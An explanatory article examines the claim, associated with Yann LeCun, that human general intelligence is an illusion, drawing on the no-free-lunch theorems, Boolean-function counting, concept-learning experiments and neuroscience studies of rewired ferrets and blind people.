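# Is "General Intelligence" a Coherent Concept? The Claim That Human Generality Is an Illusion

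## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

General intelligence is the ability to learn or perform well across a wide range of tasks. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the phrase, and many of them take humans as the standard example, because the same person can learn to cook and to read a contract, while a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. AI companies adopted both the phrase and the human example when they made "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) their goal. People still disagree about how wide the range must be and who chooses it, and some researchers think it is a mistake to use humans as the example. Their view, the illusion claim, is that humans are specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot conceive of the tasks they would fail.

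The dispute reached a wide audience in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast episode dated 15 December, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the concept to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at some length.

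"Universal intelligence" is a technical term that Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to do well across all computable environments, roughly every situation that a computer program could simulate. Hassabis did not claim that humans have this ability, and he granted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around whatever it is learning. He wrote that the architecture of a general system is, in principle, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he counted the human brain as such a system, an approximate Turing machine (the idealised computer of mathematical theory). LeCun had pointed to how badly people play chess, but Hassabis found it more telling that people invented chess and 747s at all.

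LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He makes the same point in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google, where he says, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with." He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so he and Hassabis are not arguing about whether AI can reach the human level. But the dispute isn't only about vocabulary, because they also disagree about how much a human mind can learn.

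In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors turned the view into a formal position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Their first thesis is that "Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way". They think people who disagree conflate two ideas. One is that an average educated adult can do a great many broadly useful things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence as a whole can specialise to any given task, whether medicine or plumbing. They call both ideas circular because people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. This objection is fair against anyone who chooses the tasks by looking at human accomplishments. It would not apply to someone who chose them another way, for instance from the problems that animals in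 general face, and then found that humans did well on them.

LeCun had made this argument before. In August 2019 he told Lex Fridman, in the AI Podcast clip *Yann LeCun*, that human intelligence is "nothing like general". He supported this by counting the functions a visual system might have to compute and with a thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" on the same grounds.

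### Tasks, learners, task ranges and biases

Four ordinary notions do most of the work in this dispute.

A *task* is a situation together with a standard of success. For example, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a task, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed as a test for machines. Most adults would pass if the coffee only had to be drinkable, but most would fail if a professional taster had to approve it. Much of the argument over whether humans are "good at" something depends on a standard that nobody has stated.

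A *learner* is anything whose performance at a task improves with experience. Being able to learn a task is different from already being able to do it, as with a child who can't yet ride a bicycle but can learn to with a week of practice. Goldfeder and colleagues use this distinction as one of two axes for sorting definitions of AGI. Some definitions concern what a system can do straight away, and others concern what it can learn to do.

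Their other axis is scope, which concerns the *task range*, the set of tasks used to judge an intelligence and the weight given to each. A decathlon's task range is ten events, weighted by a scoring table. If a long swim replaced the pole vault, a different athlete might win, even with everyone's abilities unchanged. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The same person can look very poor when judged on the widest scope and excellent on the narrowest.

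*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions a learner brings to its data, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. Suppose a toddler hears "dog" while an adult points at a spaniel. The word might mean the tail, the colour brown, or anything on a lead. Toddlers mostly guess that it names the whole animal and others like it, and they learn quickly because adults mostly use words that way. In a community whose words worked differently, the same bias would slow them down. Both sides accept that no single method works best on every problem, an idea David Wolpert and William Macready made precise in 1997 in one of the "no free lunch" theorems. LeCun infers from results of this kind that intelligence has to be specialised. Hassabis thinks they show a practical limit on finite systems but don't rule out general intelligence in principle.

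### The illusion claim in five steps

LeCun has made his case mostly in conversation, a remark at a time. Together with the 2026 paper, the remarks add up to an argument of five steps:

1. People can judge their own intelligence only on tasks they can conceive of.
2. Vastly more tasks exist than people can conceive of.
3. People would fail at most of those tasks.
4. So the impression of being general is no evidence of being general, and humans are in fact specialised.
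5. So "general intelligence" means no more than "human-level intelligence".

Step 1 is close to a tautology, and LeCun has more or less presented it as one. In a talk at Columbia University, reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that the problems people can imagine "are problems we can fathom or imagine". But the step holds only if "conceive" means something closer to understanding a task than to specifying it. A person can specify a task (find the rule that sorts these million-digit strings into two piles) without any idea how to do it. If specifying is enough, people can conceive of many tasks they have no hope of doing, and can judge themselves on those tasks too.

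For step 2, LeCun gave Fridman an example from physics. A few quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, describe a gas well enough for most purposes, but a complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the difference between the two descriptions entropy, and people experience the energy in the untracked motion as heat. LeCun thinks it "very possible" that the molecules move with some strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. The example illustrates how much can escape a mind, but that structure is a conjecture, and the example fits the illusion claim less well than it first appears to. The claim requires a *blind spot*, meaning a task or truth that a mind cannot grasp and whose absence it does not notice. Physicists know that they are leaving out the details of the molecules, and they use entropy to measure how much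 they leave out.

The same difficulty affects the evidence for step 3. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that most people cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven, that the best human player loses to a computer, and that many animals do things humans can't, such as echolocation. These examples are true, and they show that human abilities are uneven. But people noticed all of these limits, and they built the computers that revealed their limits at chess. The examples therefore support calling human intelligence "specialised", but they don't support Goldfeder and colleagues' explanation that humans feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". LeCun needs a different kind of argument to show that humans have weaknesses they can't perceive. He relies chiefly on the counting argument, which shows that some tasks must be out of reach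 without identifying which ones.

Step 4 draws two conclusions that need different support. The first, that humans' impression of their own generality is no evidence for it, follows fairly directly from the first two steps, just as someone who has only taken exams they wrote themselves learns little from passing them all. The second, that humans are specialised, does not follow from those steps, because humans could be general without being justified in thinking so. It also needs step 3, which supports it only if the range of tasks used to judge generality gives real weight to tasks humans cannot conceive of. If those tasks have no weight, a person could fail all of them and be no less general.

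As for step 5, LeCun has stated the conclusion at several strengths. In Paris he called AGI a misnomer, the wrong name for a real thing. On the podcast he said the concept "makes absolutely no sense". He told Manyika that there "can never be a completely general intelligence", which treats the concept as meaningful but says that nothing could satisfy it. The last two claims differ, because a concept can make sense even if nothing satisfies it, as "perfectly frictionless surface" does. LeCun and Manyika discuss complete generality in much the same way, as an ideal that conflicts with the no free lunch theorems. The first four steps best support the charge of misnomer. If humans are specialised, then a definition like the one Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which requires a machine to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", describes something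 real and measurable under a misleading name. Goldfeder and colleagues classify that definition as inconsistent on the ground that what it defines is not general, but the inconsistency is between the label and the definition, so a new label would remove it.

### Four meanings of "general"

Much of the exchange between LeCun and Hassabis depends on which of four things "general" means.

"General" can mean able to perform well at every task, without exception. Nobody in the dispute believes this of humans. In his concession about finite systems, Hassabis accepts that no practical system, human or artificial, is general in this sense. LeCun says that no completely general intelligence can exist, but Hassabis, his main opponent, does not claim that one can.

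"General" can mean *able to learn anything*. Hassabis uses it this way, at least in the part of his reply about Turing machines, and Elon Musk publicly took his side. A system can be general in this sense however little it can do now. It may be unable to play chess today, for example, but still be able to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the charge of confusing this ability with universal intelligence and say that humans have neither. Their main reason is that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". Hassabis, however, had included the condition "given enough time and memory". His claim about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and their claim about what it can learn with the resources it has may both be true. The remaining question is which of these abilities should be called generality.

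General intelligence can also mean a single ability behind many skills. Psychologists often use the term for the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Goldfeder and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the mind is "a collection of specialized capabilities" shaped by evolution. Whether a mind is general in this sense depends on how it works inside, which is largely independent of how much it can do. A mind made of many specialized parts might still cover an enormous range, just as a Swiss army knife handles many jobs with a separate blade for each. A single ability might also be useful for only one kind of task.

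Finally, "general" can mean *broad by comparison* with other animals or with machines. This is probably what most people mean when they call humans general, and it is what Fridman meant in 2019 when he objected that human learning is "perhaps not arbitrarily general" but still covers a remarkable number of domains. LeCun replied that people "can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension". That is a good answer to the claim that humans can learn everything, but Fridman had just said he didn't believe that. Earlier in the conversation, LeCun had started to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something else, but Fridman interrupted before he could name it.

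Much of the discussion about current AI also uses the comparative meaning. In an article quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that we infer general intelligence in other people from their behaviour and conversation, and that we do so on weaker evidence than today's language models provide. Their standard is an ordinary person, so tasks beyond all human comprehension are irrelevant. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, uses two of the meanings in a single assessment that The Decoder reported in 2026. He says that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, which is a judgement of breadth. He also says they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs, which concerns what a system can come to do more than what it already does.

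The five steps succeed against "good at everything", but nobody defends that meaning. They do not mention dogs or chess programs, so they have no bearing on whether a person is broader than either. They also leave open whether one ability or many lies behind human skills. The actual dispute is over "able to learn anything", and the answer depends on what resources the learner is allowed and whether every possible task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal for AI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, that covers only tasks with some utility, to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones. If useless tasks don't count against a machine, it is not obvious why they should count against a person. They would answer that they never call their machine general and that they object to the word for people and machines alike.

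## The argument from all possible tasks

LeCun uses arithmetic to support steps 2 and 3 of the illusion claim, that vastly more tasks exist than people can conceive of and that people would fail at most of them. He treats a picture as a pattern of signals in a bundle of nerve fibres, each either firing or silent, and a visual task as a yes-or-no question about that pattern, such as "is there a cat in this picture?" He then compares the number of possible questions with the number a brain could answer.

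### Counting the functions

Two fibres, for example, can be in four states: both silent, only the left one firing, only the right one firing, or both firing. A yes-or-no task assigns one of two answers to each state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tasks. One is "yes if both are firing", and another is "yes if exactly one is". Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function. In general, n binary inputs have 2^n states and allow 2^(2^n) Boolean functions, a number that grows very fast with n.

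| Binary inputs | Input states | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 52 | about 4.5 × 10^15 | about 2^(4.5 × 10^15) |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the last row of the table applies to LeCun's argument, and the exponent alone there has 301,030 digits. In his December 2025 reply to Hassabis on X, he compared that number of functions with a generous estimate of how many the brain can compute. If a brain has 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Brains can therefore differ in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways, so they can compute at most that many functions of the million fibres, a practically zero share of all the possible functions.

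When LeCun gave the argument on the AI Podcast in 2019, he said the number of functions was two to the one million, which is the number of input states. The argument would fail with that figure, because 2^1,000,000 is far smaller than 2^(3.2 × 10^15), and a brain would then be able to represent every function. The 2025 post gives the correct figure.

With that figure, the argument holds for far fewer than a million fibres. The brain LeCun describes has enough bits to store an answer for each of the roughly 2.3 × 10^15 states of 51 inputs, but 52 inputs have about 4.5 × 10^15 states, which is too many. A black-and-white picture eight pixels square has 64 inputs, so nearly all the yes-or-no questions that could be asked about such pictures already exceed that brain's capacity.

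Steps 2 and 3 are therefore true if every Boolean function is a task and all of them count equally, but on those terms they are true of any physical system. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the matter and radiation in the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits. A memory of that size could store the answers for any Boolean function of up to 298 inputs, but no more. A black-and-white picture 18 pixels square has 324. Lloyd's larger estimate of 10^120 bits, which includes gravity, raises the limit only to 398 inputs. In 2019 LeCun called humans "ridiculously specialized", and by this standard a computer made of everything in the observable universe would be too. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept that, since they think nothing can be general over all computable tasks. But then the count gives no reason to call humans more specialised than anything else.

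Almost all the missing functions are also too irregular to describe briefly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the standard bound that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more. At most one string in 512, for example, can be shortened by ten bits or more. A Boolean function can be written as a string that lists its answers, so almost every function of a million binary inputs has no description much shorter than a list of 2^1,000,000 answers. Nobody could set such a function as a task, because no short rule describes it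 and no examiner could store the answers. People don't fail at these functions the way they fail at chess, where a better player can show them what they did wrong.

LeCun's bound also allows a reading more favorable to humans. The number 2^(3.2 × 10^15) is roughly the number of different descriptions that fit into 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes. The count therefore doesn't rule out that a brain could represent every function with a description of up to about that length. Real brains surely can't, but the reasons for thinking so come from biology and psychology rather than from the count.

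### The no-free-lunch theorem

The counting argument limits what a brain can represent, while the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, limit what any method can learn or find. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied search, in which an algorithm tests one point after another of an unknown function, for example to find its lowest value. They proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions, on any measure of performance, as long as repeat visits to the same point don't count. An algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems must therefore do worse on average over the rest. For example, a method that walks downhill is no better on average over all functions at finding the lowest point than one that walks uphill.

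Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem about learning from examples, which a lamp with two switches can illustrate. Suppose someone tries three of the four settings (both switches off, only the left on, only the right on) and the lamp stays dark each time. Of the 16 possible functions from switch settings to "lit" or "dark", two fit these results. Either the lamp needs both switches on, or it never lights. Whichever three settings they try and whatever they see, two functions remain, and they disagree about the fourth setting. So a learner who always guesses "lit", one who always guesses "dark" and one who reasons carefully from the evidence are each right about the untried setting for 8 of the 16 functions.

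The equality covers the full distribution of errors as well as the average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning, from the previous days alone, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

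In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself to far beyond the human level. He wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. On his account, humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are specialised in the problem of being octopuses.

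Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem more narrowly, to reject definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They also restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This may be good advice for engineers, but it is a different argument, because the theorem holds even for algorithms with unlimited energy. It also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, which is often false, since a child who learns to read also gets better at history and geography.

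### What an equal weighting assumes

A common reply is that an intelligence doesn't need to perform well everywhere. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting because doing well in most environments would be enough. But this reply fails unless it also changes how environments are counted. If every function counts equally, most environments are as patternless as coin flips, so doing well in most of them is nearly as hopeless as doing well in all of them.

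Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that weighting all functions equally means assuming the next answer is always fifty-fifty, however many examples one has seen. This is why, in the lamp example, the three dark settings told the learner nothing about the fourth. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it's unsurprising that all learners do equally well under it.

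Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related point against Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which compares ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. One of them is Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from assuming at the outset that every degree of bias is equally likely. Under this rule, the probability that the next flip is heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who uses the rule doesn't need to know in advance which side the coin favors.

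A predictor that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, still gives heads a probability of one-half after a thousand heads in a row. On its assumption, a thousand heads and then a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. Laplace's rule does worse than this predictor if the coin is fair, but not by much. If a thousand flips split evenly, Laplace's rule gives the sequence that occurred about one twenty-fifth of the probability that the fifty-fifty predictor gives it. If all thousand come up heads, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, while the fifty-fifty predictor gives it 1 in 2^1,000, where 2^1,000 is a number with 302 digits.

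Yudkowsky uses coin flips to rank predictors by generality. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also spot the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third probability of heads. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above the person. This idealised method considers every computable pattern and favours the simpler ones, but no real computer could carry it out. He grants that humans "aren't absolutely general". They can work on the Moon because what they learned on Earth still holds there, but they couldn't work in a universe where an electron's charge was unrelated to its charge a moment before.

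So Yudkowsky agrees with LeCun about the widest possible range of tasks but denies that this range matters. His ordering also answers Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem, since it compares predictors over many problems at once. The ordering is rough, because people see streaks in random flips and would probably predict worse than Laplace's rule on many ordinary coins. It also assumes that the extra patterns people can spot tend to occur in the world.

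Wolpert and Macready wrote in the 1997 paper that the problems people face in practice are certainly not an even mix of all functions, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving results about other weightings. But Wolpert insists that an uneven mix doesn't in itself favour any particular learner. A learner's success depends on how well its biases match the problems it meets. Someone who expected every trend to reverse would do badly in a world where trends continue, even though that world is regular. Anyone who answers Chollet by pointing out that the world is regular therefore still has to show that human biases suit its regularities.

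Wolpert wants anyone who prefers one learner to another to justify weighting some problems more heavily than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he hasn't justified weighting them equally, or even the idea that the universe draws learning problems from a probability distribution. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that every algorithm that relies on data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This is enough to support LeCun's remark to Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence, but it doesn't make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so there is no best learner in that setting, but some are more general than others.

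They also raise the possibility that the theorems don't apply to everyday human reasoning, or even to science. The theorems cover fixed rules that lead from data to conclusions. Many standard learning methods also need a model, which is a set of candidate explanations chosen for the problem at hand, and these methods can be judged by how well they do with that model. A scientist who drops one kind of explanation for another is changing the model. LeCun could reply that the scientist's brain chooses the model, based on inherited wiring and past experience. If so, a scientist's whole career could be described as one very complicated rule from data to conclusions, and the weaker claim would apply to that rule too.

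Whether one set of biases can suit many kinds of problem is partly an empirical question, and Goldblum and colleagues studied it in machine learning. They first used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, and the labels shrank so much that the researchers could rule out random labelling with great confidence. They then took tables of data on topics such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained convolutional networks on the results. LeCun pioneered these networks for recognising images, and they have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is useless for such tables. The networks still did well, and the researchers could explain nearly all of their success by a bias towards simple solutions. The language model GPT-3 had the same bias, giving exponentially lower probability to number sequences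 that needed longer formulas. Even networks with random, untrained settings were biased towards simple sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle problems from many fields, and that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how much bias to build in. Their evidence undermines the argument that, because of the theorem, every problem needs its own specialist. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people compiled the datasets and tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. LeCun could object that humans have again designed the test themselves. Yudkowsky's Moon example is less open to that objection, since nobody chose the Moon for its resemblance to Earth, and the same physics turned out to hold there.

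### Which functions people can learn

If most problems in the world have short descriptions, it matters which small fraction of all possible functions humans can learn. Human learning could fairly be called specialised if those functions are an arbitrary collection that happened to help our ancestors survive. But if they are the simple functions, human learning would suit any regular world fairly well, including parts of it that our ancestors never encountered.

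In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman tested how hard people find different Boolean functions to learn. He used drawings of amoebas with three or four features that could each take two values, such as the size or shading of the nucleus. Participants saw every possible amoeba on a screen, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species, for ten to twenty seconds, depending on the concept. They then saw the amoebas again one at a time and said which ones belonged. Feldman tested 215 people on 41 types of concept, which covered every type with three or four features where the smaller group, whether members or non-members, contained two to four amoebas.

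He measured each concept's complexity by the length of its shortest logical formula, counting every mention of a feature. "The nucleus is large" has length 1. "The nucleus is large and dark, or neither" has length 4, because its formula mentions each feature twice. In the hardest of the classic three-feature concepts, an amoeba belongs to the species if an even number of the three features are present. The shortest known formula for that concept has length 10.

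People made more mistakes as the formulas got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together these two factors accounted for about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.50), and Feldman attributed the rest to influences he hadn't identified. He concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its mathematical complexity more than "some idiosyncratic and uniquely human bias". If he is right, the functions people learn easily are not an arbitrary subset, at least among functions this small.

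*Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) qualifies this result. It points out that the order of difficulty that logical complexity predicts for the six classic three-feature concepts appears only when adults sort objects by features that are easy to tell apart, like size and shape. When the features are hard to separate, as with the brightness, hue and saturation of a colour, the order changes, and the "both or neither" concept becomes harder than several concepts with longer formulas. Experimenters found this concept unusually hard for young children and rhesus monkeys too. Neither feature helps on its own, so the concept is easier for someone looking for a rule than for someone going by overall resemblance.

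Pape and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how uncertain the answer remains once some of the features are known. It reproduces the usual adult order of difficulty when it uses the most informative features, and the other order when it averages over all of them. In both orders, the one-feature concept is the easiest and the "even number" concept the hardest. So learners of every kind seem to find simple concepts easier, though which concepts are simple varies between learners.

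The design also has limits. Most such experiments, including Feldman's, use concepts with only one shortest rule, as *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* points out, while real situations often fit several. The length of a formula also depends on which features the experimenters choose. Switching from one descriptive language to another provably changes complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount matters a great deal when the longest formulas have only a dozen or so terms.

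*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a much larger set of problems. The researchers analysed wrong answers from more than 1,700 people to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. In each puzzle the solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, then kept the edited programs that exactly reproduced a person's wrong answer. They found matches for 49 per cent of the wrong answers they considered. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fitted the surrounding cells, but many people applied a single fixed flip.

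On the puzzles with a hand-written correct program, the programs behind the wrong answers were on average 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. The editing method could shorten programs but not lengthen them, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by only 5 per cent. The difference suggests that people who get a puzzle wrong tend to settle for a simpler rule. Only 1.7 per cent of the matched answers came from a rule that fitted all the examples the person had seen, so most people had stopped at a rule that those examples contradicted. An expectation that the world is simple may therefore not explain why they settled for simpler rules. AI reasoning models made the same kinds of error, and the amount of simplification depended on their reasoning effort. LeGris and colleagues compare the pattern to satisficing, which means accepting an answer that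 seems good enough in order to save effort.

Neural networks, which did not evolve as humans did, also find simple functions easier to learn. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found that the effort simple neural networks need to learn a Boolean category correlates with its logical complexity. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught language models an invented word for a numerical concept by giving them 20 labelled examples. The average accuracy of the largest model they tested fell from 90 per cent on concepts with one logical or arithmetical operation to 74 per cent on concepts with five. Language models might have picked up this preference from human writing, but that can't explain the result for simple networks that learn from scratch. A preference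 for simplicity looks more like a common property of learners than a human peculiarity.

But people can't always learn a function that has a short description. A few lines of code will print the digits of π, yet someone who saw a long stretch from the middle would take them for random. "Yes if an odd number of the fibres are firing" is a short rule even for a million fibres, but nobody could apply it to a picture at a glance. Someone who was told the rule could apply it by patiently counting from a printout, but would be very unlikely to discover it from examples. People therefore seem able to learn mostly simple functions, but not all simple ones, and which ones they miss depends on how their senses and brains are built.

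## What human perception and learning take for granted

In the 2019 AI Podcast clip, LeCun used an imaginary operation to illustrate how a brain's construction limits what it can learn. He told Fridman to suppose that someone cut his optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected its million fibres in a fixed, random order. Everything the eye picks up would still reach the brain, but signals from two neighbouring points in the world would arrive in distant parts of the visual cortex. LeCun said that neurons there connect only locally, so those receiving two halves of the same edge could not combine them. He was sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation took place in infancy.

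If he is right, the visual cortex is specialised for input in which neighbouring signals belong together. The claim that human generality is an illusion requires the person to be specialised in the same way, and that does not yet follow, because people can find things out by means other than sight.

### Why the fibres are in order

LeCun and John Denker first used the optic nerve in 1992, to make a different point. Bengio and LeCun repeat the argument in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007). They write that if every ordering of the fibres were equally likely at the outset, the genome would have too few bits to specify the right one and a lifetime would be too short to learn it. The claim about the genome looks too strong. Specifying one ordering of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, and the human genome's three billion letters can hold about six billion. Still, this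 would be a wasteful use of DNA. Embryos instead keep neighbouring fibres together as they grow by using gradients of growth chemicals, which take very little information to specify.

Bengio and LeCun find it remarkable that such a simple wiring rule works so well for vision. Their explanation is that the brain grows in the same physical space it has to model, so a rule that is easy to follow in that space also tends to fit it. They call local wiring a *broad prior*, meaning an inductive bias that helps with a wide range of tasks, as opposed to a strong prior, which helps with only a few.

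Twelve years later, LeCun cited the same local wiring to Fridman as an example of specialisation. The two descriptions are compatible because each is relative to a different range of tasks. Local wiring is useless for almost all possible functions of a million inputs, but useful for practically any picture of a world in which nearby points tend to belong to the same object, whether the picture shows a savannah or a circuit board.

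### Rewired ferrets

In the real experiments closest to LeCun's operation, scientists rerouted the fibres from the eye without scrambling them. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex usually contains a one-dimensional map ordered by pitch. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that in the rewired animals it contained an orderly two-dimensional map of the retina.

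*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Many neurons in a normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and those that respond best to the same angle sit together in patches arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective about angles, but their map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The connections within the cortex had changed too. An injected tracer showed about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex, but about four in normal auditory cortex.

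Input therefore partly shapes the wiring inside the cortex, which is less fixed than LeCun's description suggests. But the connections in question were only a few millimetres long, so they could hardly reunite signals that a device had scattered at random over the whole visual cortex.

Sur and two other colleagues also tested whether ferrets could use the rewired pathway. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they rewired only one half of the brain and trained the animals to go left when a light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound. When they then presented lights to the rewired half, where the signals went to the auditory cortex, the ferrets went left. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision. Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experienced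 the lights as visual, but the result shows only that they grouped these lights with other lights and not with sounds.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that when the experimenters then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the response to light nearly disappeared but the response to sound did not. Destroying the ordinary visual pathway made no significant difference, so the auditory cortex was producing the response to light. Makin and Krakauer still think that people read too much into the experiment. The auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuits, and the auditory cortex may simply have applied its usual operations to a new input. They point out that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, could have done the same.

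If they are right, the ferrets are poor evidence that any piece of cortex can learn anything. They are also poor evidence against LeCun, because the fibres kept roughly their original order, so neighbouring signals still belonged together even though the auditory cortex was receiving them from a new sense.

### The visual cortex of blind people

In people born blind, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. To test whether this activity contributes anything, researchers have disrupted it with magnetic pulses applied through the skull. Makin and Krakauer report that pulses at the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air. In another experiment, pulses at the same place made blind people give more wrong answers when they had to come up with verbs, chiefly ones with the wrong meaning.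 The pulses didn't affect sighted people. But the effects of a pulse spread beyond its target, and Makin and Krakauer find it suspicious that disrupting the visual cortex harmed Braille reading more than disrupting the area that handles touch and movement for the reading hand.

The age at which people lose their sight also matters. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, played people sentences and backwards speech, which has much the same sounds but no meaning. Visual areas on the left side of the brain responded more to the sentences in people born blind, but not in people who had gone blind later.

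Language seems very different from vision, so this looks like strong evidence that the visual cortex is not specialised for seeing. Makin and Krakauer generally argue that such changes amplify abilities sighted people already have. The evidence on whether language is one of these abilities is mixed. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* (Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in sighted people, but *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025) reports that spoken words reduced activity in sighted people's visual cortex to below its resting level. The later paper suggests that the tasks may explain the difference, since the 2023 study had people think about meaning and the 2025 study had them change the grammatical form of words.

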